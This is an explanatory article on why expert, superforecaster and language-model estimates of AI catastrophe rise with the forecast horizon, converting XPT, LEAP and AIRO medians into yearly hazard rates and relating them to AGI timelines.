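# Why expert AI risk estimates change so much with the forecast horizon

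## What it means for a risk estimate to depend on its horizon

An AI risk forecast estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster by some date, and the estimate depends heavily on that date. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, the median expert on the panel put the chance of a global AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The same group gave both figures in the same weeks, so news or changed minds don't explain the gap. Some of it exists because the second figure covers 70 more years. Respondents may also expect AI to grow more dangerous, or they may answer questions about distant dates differently from questions about near ones.

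### Probabilities that accumulate

A forecast's horizon is the period it covers, given as an end date ("by 2100") or a length of time ("within 12 months"). In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by language models. The median forecast of four models on AIRO was 0.01% for an AI catastrophe within 12 months and 12.3% for one by 2100.

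A forecast of catastrophe "by 2100" is a cumulative probability, the chance that one happens at any time up to that date, whether in 2027 or 2099. Every future with a catastrophe by 2030 is also a future with a catastrophe by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses a similar example, the total number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, which cannot fall from one year to the next. A forecaster who gave 5% for 2030 and 3% for 2100 would be making a logical error, whatever the truth about AI.

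A rise therefore proves nothing on its own. Even someone who expected AI to stay exactly as it is today, and to pose some small danger, would have to give a higher figure for 2100 than for an earlier year. Following the rule also doesn't make a forecast accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) adjusted a set of forecasts until they satisfied this rule and two others, and their Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened) barely improved. When a language model revised the forecasts to make them consistent with the same rules, it succeeded, but the score got about 4% worse.

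The size of the rise and its shape over time need justifying. The hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet, helps with both. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. When the risk is small, this difference hardly matters, and a constant hazard produces a probability that grows almost in proportion to the number of years.

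The LEAP figures happen to fit that pattern. The period from mid-2026 to the end of 2100 is nearly seventeen times as long as the period to the end of 2030, and 5% is nearly seventeen times 0.3%. Someone who assumed a fixed hazard of about 0.07% a year could have given both answers. The panelists may not have reasoned this way, though, because a series of medians need not follow any one person's curve, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

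### Why the choice of date matters

Two officials with the same beliefs about the risk in every year of the century may recommend quite different budgets if one reads only the 2030 figure and the other reads only the 2100 figure. The first sees a risk of three in a thousand, and the second sees a risk of one in twenty within the lifetime of many children already born.

British risk planning shows how this can happen. In *Climate Change* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said the National Risk Register focuses on emergencies likely to occur over the next two to five years. For the 2023 edition, officials placed 89 risks on a likelihood scale from less than 0.2% to more than 25%, using a five-year window for accidents and natural events and a two-year window for attacks, as ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported. A 0.3% risk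 by 2030 would be near the bottom of that scale, although the register scores impact separately, so a low likelihood alone does not make a risk a low priority. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) separately covers 26 medium- and long-term risks.

If a 5% chance by 2100 is spread evenly, it comes to roughly 0.3% in each five-year period, and the two documents would describe the same steady risk. But if most of the 5% falls in the 2040s, an official who waits for the five-year figure to rise will start preparing late. And if the long-range figure depends heavily on how people reason about distant dates, an official who budgets by it will be relying on a number supported by little evidence.

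### The terms of the forecasts

In the LEAP questions, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), an event counts as a catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, measured against the population when those five years began. With today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. Other studies use a much lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counted outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Its experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level between 2025 and 2030. Those figures are over thirty times LEAP's for about the same years. The panels also differed, but the lower threshold probably explains most of the gap.

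Extinction is a much higher bar. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran with 169 forecasters in 2022, defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the tournament's median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI.

About half of the XPT's participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of very accurate predictions. The label comes from a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts how the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked the top 2% of their volunteers and put them in teams. Superforecasters' record rests mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence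 it carries over to AI or to distant dates. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, about a sixth of the AI experts' figure.

The median is the middle answer when all answers are put in order, and the mean is their average. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9% because a minority gave very high answers. The median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

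A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach some level of ability. In spring 2026 LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all economically useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance of AGI, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050.

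A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occurs. Nobody can check this for AI catastrophe, because it has never happened and the forecasts for 2100 will not resolve for decades. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about AGI, on which experts have no track record. Short-term questions are a weak substitute. Accuracy on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was almost unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risk.

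### What could produce the rise

The simplest explanation is that a longer period gives a catastrophe more years in which to happen. If that were the only cause, small probabilities would grow roughly in proportion to the length of the period, whether the danger came from AI or something else. The XPT's forecasts of nuclear catastrophe come close to this. The period to 2100 was between nine and ten times as long as the period to 2030, and the superforecasters' median rose eightfold, from 0.50% to 4%. Their figure for AI catastrophe rose more than two hundredfold, from 0.01% to 2.13%, which the extra years alone cannot explain.

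Expected growth in AI capability could explain why risk estimates change so much with the horizon. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes. A forecaster who worries mainly about step hazard should give estimates that rise steeply around the expected date of AGI and then flatten. One who worries mainly about state hazard should expect the total risk to keep rising for as long as dangerous systems remain in use. In either case, the estimates should depend on when the forecaster expects AGI. If two people agree on how dangerous AGI would be but expect it fifteen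 years apart, their estimates should differ sharply for 2050 and much less for 2100. Telling forecasters to assume fast progress should also raise their near-term estimates, as it did in LEAP, where the Forecasting Research Institute found a median of 1% by 2030 under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress.

Even when a risk estimate rises faster than the length of exposure, that is weak evidence that forecasters expect the danger to grow. The XPT also asked about catastrophes from non-anthropogenic causes, including asteroids and volcanoes, whose rate should barely change within a century. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.0026% to 0.05%, about nineteenfold, or twice what a constant hazard would give. This may only reflect the difficulty of stating very small percentages precisely, but it is still a reason to look for causes unrelated to AI.

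One possible explanation is that people picture distant events more abstractly than near ones, an idea psychologists call construal level theory. A forecaster asked about next year may think through the specific steps a disaster would require, but one asked about 2095 may rely on a general story about powerful machines, which could raise or lower the estimate depending on the story. If abstraction matters, distance should affect estimates even for periods of the same length, so people should judge the single year 2095 differently from the single year 2030 for a risk they believe is constant. Asking them to write out a concrete path to the event should shrink the difference.

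In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published analysis of the XPT, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They take this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence more freely when embarrassing feedback on their accuracy is further off. The pattern could also reflect beliefs about timing, since anyone who expects dangerous AI to arrive after 2030 would give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Timing less easily explains why the same people overestimated others' long-range forecasts.

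Inattention to the length of the period works in the opposite direction. It can make estimates rise less with the horizon than they would if respondents paid attention to the dates. A respondent who thinks "an AI catastrophe is possible but unlikely" may write 2% whether the question covers five years or seventy-five. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) connects this to scope insensitivity, the tendency to adjust a judgment too little for the size of what is in question. Checking that the estimate for a later date is no lower than the estimate for an earlier one does not catch the problem, because equal figures for 2030 and 2100 pass. The effect should be strongest when separate groups each see only one date, since they have no other date to compare it with.

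A longer horizon can also change which outcome forecasters have in mind. They may think of a sudden attack when asked about 2030, but of a slow loss of human control that no death count would capture when asked about 2100 or "the long run". If so, estimates should rise more steeply with the horizon when the outcome is loosely worded than when it is tightly defined, for example by a fixed threshold such as LEAP's 10%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people concerned about AI and sceptics differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100. On a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both the horizon and the outcome changed between the two questions, so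 either or both could explain the smaller gap.

Question format is the easiest of these explanations to test, because researchers can assign formats at random and compare groups whose beliefs are the same on average. Grace and colleagues did this with forecasts of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the others gave years for fixed probabilities. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. For catastrophe forecasts, a format effect would change the curve when respondents see one date instead of three, or name a year instead of a percentage.

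## Estimates at each horizon and the arithmetic of accumulating risk

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked three groups of forecasters much the same question about how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Every group gave higher probabilities for later dates, but some of the rises are far steeper than others. Simple arithmetic shows how much of each rise the extra years can account for.

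### Who gave the forecasts

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Participants worked in teams through four stages. As they discussed the questions, they revised their individual forecasts and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. They forecast catastrophe and extinction separately for several dates, the last being 2100, according to the study's lead author in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Hadshar reports that 30 AI experts answered the question on AI catastrophe and 29 answered the one on extinction.

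The organisers could not reward accuracy directly for dates after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned a higher score the closer they came. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

LEAP surveys a broader panel of 339 experts every month, as Murphy and colleagues describe. The ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included the questions on catastrophe, and panelists gave written reasons with their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, but the medians used here are not conditional on either.

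The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses forecasts from the four language models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one model per family. The launch forecasts, made on 10 September 2026, came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of key sources. The process repeats every week.

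| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts (2022) | AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts (2022) | Extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts (May–June 2026) | AI catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
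| AIRO language models (September 2026) | AI catastrophe | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

AIRO also has a figure for the 12 months after the forecast, 0.01%.

From the 2030 horizon to the 2100 horizon, the XPT experts' median for AI catastrophe rises 34-fold, about twice as steeply as LEAP's, and the superforecasters' median for extinction rises 3,800-fold. These multiples are hard to compare because someone forecasting in 2026 has about half as much time left before the end of 2030 as someone forecasting in 2022. The 2026 figures would rise more steeply even if both groups expected the same constant yearly risk. Hazard rates avoid this problem by expressing every forecast as a risk per year.

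### From cumulative probability to yearly hazard

Suppose the hazard is a constant *h* per year. Divide a period of *T* years into *n* short steps. The chance of getting through one step without a catastrophe is 1 − *hT/n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. As the steps get shorter, the product approaches exp(−*hT*), where exp is the exponential function. The cumulative probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

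P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

With *h* at 0.1% a year, the formula gives 0.5% after five years, 2.5% after 25 and 7.2% after 75.

The same reasoning works backwards. Call the cumulative probabilities for two dates P1 and P2. The chance of reaching the first date safely is 1 − P1, and the chance of reaching the second is 1 − P2. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of getting safely from one date to the other, and the average hazard in between is:

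h = ln[(1 − P1) / (1 − P2)] / years between the dates

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes the exponential. The LEAP experts gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If each date means the end of the year, the hazard between 2030 and 2050 is ln(0.997/0.98), or 0.0172, divided by 20 years, which is 0.00086, or 0.086% a year. The first period, from the middle of the survey to the end of 2030, is about 4.6 years long and has a hazard of 0.065% a year. For the 50 years after 2050, the hazard is 0.062% a year. As a check, multiplying each hazard by the length of its period and adding the results gives 0.0513, and 1 − exp(−0.0513) is 5%, the experts' figure for 2100.

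For small risks, subtracting one probability from the other and dividing by the number of years between them gives almost the same answer as the full formula. This shortcut becomes less accurate as the risk accumulates. For AIRO's last 50 years, it gives 0.126% a year, while the full formula gives 0.139%.

Yearly hazards also help compare forecasts made over different horizons. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, as the columnist Tim Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*. Although Amodei's percentage is far higher, the two estimates imply similar yearly hazards. Hubinger's is at least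 1.05%, and Amodei's is between 0.7% and 1.4% if "a few decades" means 20 to 40 years. Both are far above the LEAP median. Hubinger's minimum is 16 times the panel's yearly hazard to 2030, although it concerns a much worse outcome.

### How much of the rise the extra years explain

The next table applies the formula to all the medians. The last column shows what each group's 2100 estimate would be if the hazard before 2030 continued unchanged, with the actual estimate in brackets. The bottom row gives the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear catastrophe for comparison.

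| Forecasters and outcome | Yearly hazard to end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Risk by 2100 at the first hazard (actual answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe | 0.065% | 0.086% | 0.062% | 4.8% (5%) |
| XPT AI experts, AI catastrophe | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 3.3% (12%) |
| XPT superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% | 0.1% (2.13%) |
| XPT AI experts, extinction from AI | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% | 0.2% (3%) |
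| XPT superforecasters, extinction from AI | 0.000012% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% | 0.001% (0.38%) |
| AIRO language models, AI catastrophe | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% | 7.8% (12.3%) |
| XPT superforecasters, nuclear catastrophe | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% | 4.7% (4%) |

Longer exposure accounts for nearly all of the rise in LEAP's estimates. The hazard goes up by about a third after 2030 and then returns to where it started. This is surprising because the group's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050. If most of the danger came from AGI, the hazard should be clearly higher after 2030 than before. Two possible explanations fit the medians. The median expert may expect safeguards to improve about as fast as AI does, or the experts may expect the danger to grow but give answers that don't rise enough with the length of the period to show it.

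Longer exposure explains much less of the increase in the XPT. If the AI experts' hazard had stayed at its pre-2030 level, they would have given about 3.3% for 2100 instead of 12%. Their hazard rises between fivefold and sixfold after 2030, then falls by more than a third after 2050. The superforecasters' hazard starts much lower, rises about thirtyfold after 2030, and falls slightly after 2050. A constant hazard would produce only a twentieth of their figure for 2100.

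The superforecasters' hazard for AI rises steeply at longer horizons, but their hazard for nuclear catastrophe is almost flat until 2050 and about a third lower afterwards. The tournament also asked about catastrophe from any cause, and the superforecasters' medians of 0.85%, 3.85% and 9.05% work out at 0.10%, 0.15% and 0.11% a year. If distant dates alone pushed estimates up, the nuclear hazard should have risen too, so the steep rise for AI probably has a lot to do with AI itself. Distance could still affect estimates for AI more than for other subjects, since the world has lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years and nobody has seen the kind of AI that most worries the forecasters.

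The superforecasters' extinction hazard is the only one that keeps rising. It is more than a hundred times higher in 2031–2050 than before 2031, and nearly five times higher again after 2050, even though their hazard for AI catastrophe then falls slightly. Their medians for catastrophe and extinction imply that about 4% of AI catastrophes before 2051 would end in extinction, and about a quarter of those in the following fifty years. The AI experts' medians imply that this share stays nearly steady from 2031 onwards, at between a fifth and a quarter.

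The arguments Hadshar collected from the teams suggest a reason for the superforecasters' pattern. Many participants thought killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Anyone who accepts that argument might think extinction requires much more powerful technology than a catastrophe does, and so expect it later. Still, the multiples are calculated from a starting forecast of one in a million, so small absolute changes in that forecast would change them a lot.

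### Why the hazard falls after 2050

In five of the six AI rows, the hazard is lower after 2050 than in the two decades before. This could be because forecasters expect a dangerous transition around the middle of the century, followed by safer decades. But uncertainty about how dangerous AI is can alone produce the same pattern, even if a forecaster expects no such improvement.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI carries a constant hazard of 2% a year and a 90% chance that it carries none. The overall hazard today is 10% of 2%, or 0.2% a year. If fifty years pass without a catastrophe, the 2% hazard looks less likely, because it would probably have caused one by then. Its probability drops from 10% to about 4%, and the overall hazard drops to about 0.08% a year. The estimate falls because of the evidence from fifty years of survival, even though the technology has not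 changed.

Uncertainty of this kind always lowers the hazard over time, so it can't explain the rise after 2030. But it could explain the fall after 2050, so that fall is poor evidence that forecasters expect AI to become safer. A flat curve such as LEAP's may likewise reflect both a belief that the danger is growing and doubt about whether it exists at all.

### How much precision the medians allow

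Some of the differences in the table, including LEAP's small bump in the middle of the century, are small enough to come from rounding or from the choice of dates. If the LEAP experts read "by 2030" as the start of that year, their first period shrinks to 3.6 years and its hazard rises to 0.084%, almost identical to the 0.086% that follows. If the median of 0.3% was rounded from anything between 0.25% and 0.35%, the first hazard could be anywhere from 0.055% to 0.076%.

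The rises in the XPT are harder to dismiss. For the AI experts' hazard to be constant up to 2050, their median for 2030 would have to be about 1.5%, over four times what they gave. The superforecasters' median would have to be about 0.21%, twenty-one times their actual answer. Many superforecasters may have typed 0.01% to mean "practically zero", without distinguishing between one in ten thousand and one in two thousand. But even if their answer were raised fivefold to 0.05%, their hazard after 2030 would still be more than five times higher than before.

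The problem is worse for extinction by 2030, because one in a million is a natural way to write a negligible chance. If the superforecasters' true belief was ten times higher, their annual hazard for the first period would be 0.00012%, and the hazard for the next period would be about twelve times higher instead of more than a hundred times. The hazard rises in both cases, but the size of the increase is mostly guesswork.

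A further difficulty is that the median for each date may belong to a different person. Imagine a panel of three:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Forecaster B | 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| Forecaster C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Median | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Forecaster A expects all the danger before 2030, B expects nearly all of it in the following two decades, and C expects nearly all of it after 2050. Their medians suggest that risk accumulates throughout the century, which none of the three believes. This can happen only when forecasters' curves cross. If everyone on a panel assumed a constant hazard, even at different levels, the same person would have the median estimate at every date, and the medians would show a constant hazard too. So we can infer from the XPT medians that at least some participants expected the danger to change, but not when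 any particular person expected it to.

Whether the AI experts' annual hazard rises or falls after 2050 depends on which experts are counted. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores. For the five AI experts in that fifth, the median probability of AI catastrophe was 0.03% by 2030, 0.5% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, or about 0.004%, 0.024% and 0.051% a year in the successive periods. Their hazard doubles after 2050, whereas the hazard for all 30 experts falls. The medians for the 16 top-scoring superforecasters were 0.001%, 0.46% and 1.82%, and their hazard rises slightly after 2050. Five people are too few to support a conclusion about the second half of the century, and thirty are not many either. But the hazard is several times higher after 2030 than before in all four groups (the experts, the superforecasters and the top scorers in each).

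The scoring method also changed for dates after 2030. Only those forecasts used reciprocal scoring, which gave participants a reason to consider other people's answers for 2050 that did not apply in the same way to 2030. Anyone who adjusted towards the expected consensus would have changed the later figures but not the 2030 one. The superforecasters' nearly flat nuclear hazard is some reassurance, because the scoring change affected those questions too.

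### Why the 2026 panel gave lower long-range figures

LEAP's median is 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100, while the XPT experts' medians were 5% and 12%. The lower LEAP figures don't necessarily mean that AI experts have become less worried about the long run, despite four years of very fast progress.

The passage of time explains almost none of this difference. If the XPT experts had kept their 2022 beliefs until mid-2026 and removed the risk for the three and a half years that had passed safely, their figure for 2100 would have fallen from 12% to about 11.9%. The same adjustment would have cut their figure for 2030 from 0.35% to about 0.2%, below the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave. The LEAP panel therefore sees more risk than the XPT experts did in the next few years and less in the rest of the century.

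However, the two groups contain different kinds of people. According to the tournament's report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement gives high priority to preventing extinction. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

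LEAP's experts are closer to a cross-section of people who work on AI or study its effects. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a staff member explained that the institute usually studies risk in separate projects, which can include people who know the relevant risk models well. A panel with fewer such people would probably give lower long-range estimates even if nobody had changed their mind since 2022.

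Evidence from the tournament makes this more likely. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. When people hold their views that firmly, a panel's median depends heavily on who joined. At both 2050 and 2100, LEAP's median is about two-fifths of the XPT experts' figure and two to three times the superforecasters', which is roughly what we would expect from a mixed group.

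None of this rules out a real change of opinion. Researchers may have gained confidence in safety methods, or decided that catastrophes on this scale are harder to cause than they had thought. To tell whether the difference comes from changed opinions or from different respondents, the institute would need to ask the same people the same question more than once. LEAP can do this because its panel answers repeated surveys, but a single wave isn't enough to distinguish the two.

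### The same shape from language models

AIRO's annual hazard also rises and then falls. It is 0.01% in the first year, 0.14% from then until the end of 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.14% afterwards. Extending the average hazard before 2030 to the end of the century would give 7.8%, so longer exposure accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 12.3% forecast. Extending the first year's hazard alone would give only 0.7%.

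Language models produce this shape even though they have no reputation to protect in 2031 and no lifetime that would make 2095 feel remote. This bears on psychological explanations such as that of Karger and colleagues, which depends on how soon a forecaster might be embarrassed. If the rise came entirely from such feelings in the forecaster at the moment of answering, AIRO's curve should not have it.

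But the models learned to forecast from human writing. If people write concretely about the next year and in broad, dramatic terms about the end of the century, a model trained on their text can reproduce the rise in their estimates without sharing whatever causes it in people. The models can also repeat good human arguments, such as that more capable AI will be harder to control. Either process would produce a rising curve, so the similarity between the models' curve and the human one is only weak evidence about whether the human curve reflects information or bias.

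The human forecasts may have influenced the models' estimates. Each model searches the web before it answers, and the XPT and LEAP results were both online by September 2026. AIRO's medians of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave four years earlier, and the last two are well above LEAP's more recent figures for 2050 and 2100. This could be a coincidence, or the models could have arrived at similar estimates independently. Checking the key sources that each model submits would help show how often it relied on published forecasts.

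AIRO's forecasts of catastrophe from any cause are a useful check on the first-year estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 0.04% within 12 months, 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. Subtracting the AI hazard leaves a rough hazard for everything else, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, of about 0.03% in the first year, 0.18% from then until the end of 2030, and 0.10% a year for the rest of the century.

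There is no obvious reason for these other dangers to become six times more likely in the autumn of 2027. An especially low figure for the coming year may be justified, because no world war or deadly pandemic is under way, and a disaster that began next spring might take more than a year to kill so many people. Whatever the reason, it applies to risks in general, so the 14-fold jump in AIRO's AI hazard after the first year is only partly about AI. The subtraction is approximate, because the two medians may come from different models and the total includes catastrophes in which AI played an indirect part.

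Four models from two companies are also less independent than four people chosen separately, since models from the same company probably share much of their training. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median is 6%, which is the midpoint of the middle two forecasts, so both of those must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore gave broadly similar forecasts, and Opus 5's was at most a third as high as any of them.

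The medians move quickly as well. In his October 2026 column, Harford gives AIRO's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, down from 6% at launch. The figure for catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%. If the 2030 forecast stayed at 0.47%, the models' average hazard for 2031 to 2050 fell from 0.29% to less than 0.24% a year, a drop of nearly a fifth or more in about six weeks.

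## How expected AI progress shapes the curve

Forecasters have reason to expect a higher hazard after 2030 than before it because the systems they fear may not exist yet. Someone who thinks today's AI is nearly harmless can still give a high risk estimate for 2100, because far more dangerous systems may exist by then. If the XPT's participants reasoned this way, the steep rise in their estimates reflects their beliefs about technology and has little to do with how distant the date is.

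Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from future systems. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about later systems that could improve themselves (Maxwell 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). According to Hadshar, the teams in the XPT argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe.

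### A model of arrival times

Suppose the danger comes from one kind of AI, such as AGI, and nobody knows when it will arrive. For each possible year, take the chance that it arrives in that year and multiply it by the chance of a catastrophe by the forecast date, given that arrival. The total risk is the sum over all the years up to the forecast date *D*:

P(D) = Σ a(t) × r(t, D)

Here *a(t)* is the chance that AGI arrives in year *t*, and *r(t, D)* is the chance that a catastrophe then follows by *D*. Futures in which AGI arrives after *D*, or never, add nothing to the estimate. A forecaster who also fears existing systems would include a separate term for them.

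The sum is easiest to calculate if any catastrophe would come soon after AGI arrives and is equally likely whenever AGI arrives. The total is then the chance of catastrophe after arrival multiplied by the chance that AGI has arrived by *D*. The table gives an invented example of two forecasters who both expect a 5% chance of catastrophe soon after arrival.

| Invented forecaster | | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
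|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline | AGI has arrived | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| | Catastrophe | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Short timeline | AGI has arrived | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| | Catastrophe | 2.5% | 4.25% | 4.75% |

The first forecaster's estimate rises ninefold between 2030 and 2100, while the second's less than doubles, although they agree about how dangerous AGI is. Short timelines flatten the curve because most of the risk falls before the first date. The two estimates differ fivefold for 2030 but by only a quarter of a percentage point for 2100, so a disagreement about timing should matter less as the horizon lengthens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters was narrower for a thousand-year horizon, though that question also covered more kinds of harm.

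Early arrival makes a lasting difference if the danger is instead a state hazard, which lasts as long as the systems are in use. Suppose AGI brings a constant hazard of 0.1% a year. If it arrives at the end of 2030, the cumulative risk is 2% by 2050 and 6.8% by 2100. If it arrives at the end of 2060, the risk is zero by 2050 and 3.9% by 2100.

### Do published timelines fit the risk curves?

The median answers from LEAP's experts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If all the risk of catastrophe came soon after AGI, half of the century's risk would fall before the end of 2050. The same experts' estimate of catastrophe risk by 2050 is close to that, at two-fifths of their estimate for 2100. A delay of a few years between AGI and catastrophe would account for the difference.

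This also makes LEAP's nearly constant hazard less puzzling. A 5% risk by 2100 and an 80% chance of AGI by then imply a risk of about 6% if AGI arrives. The panel's 0.3% risk by 2030 would then require about a 5% chance of AGI by 2030, which seems plausible for a group whose medians imply a 20% chance by 2039. AGI's chance of arriving would be about 1% a year until 2030, 1.8% a year until 2050 and 0.8% a year afterwards. The hazard would rise and fall by only about a factor of two, so a widely spread timeline can produce a hazard that looks nearly constant.

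LEAP's forecasts of smaller harms are a reason not to make too much of this fit. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Assuming such an event happens, experts put a 25% chance on it coming before about 2031 and a 50% chance on it coming before 2035, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These answers imply an annual hazard of about 3% until the end of 2031, 5% until 2035 and 4% until 2050. The hazard rises here too, although harm on this scale doesn't obviously require AGI, so a modest bump is weak evidence about what kind of AI the experts have in mind.

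The rise in the XPT is a harder test because it is much steeper. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. On a separate question, the group gave advanced AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. If the chance by 2100 is between 50% and 100%, the simple model predicts that risk rises 50- to 100-fold between 2030 and 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe risk rose about 200-fold. Beliefs about timing could therefore explain most of an increase that looks absurd if the hazard is constant. A delay between AI's arrival and a catastrophe, or the coarseness of answers like 0.01%, could explain the rest.

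### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

Comparing timelines with risk estimates shows only that the two are compatible. Conditional forecasts test more directly whether expected progress affects risk estimates, because respondents have to assume a particular speed of progress. LEAP's scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

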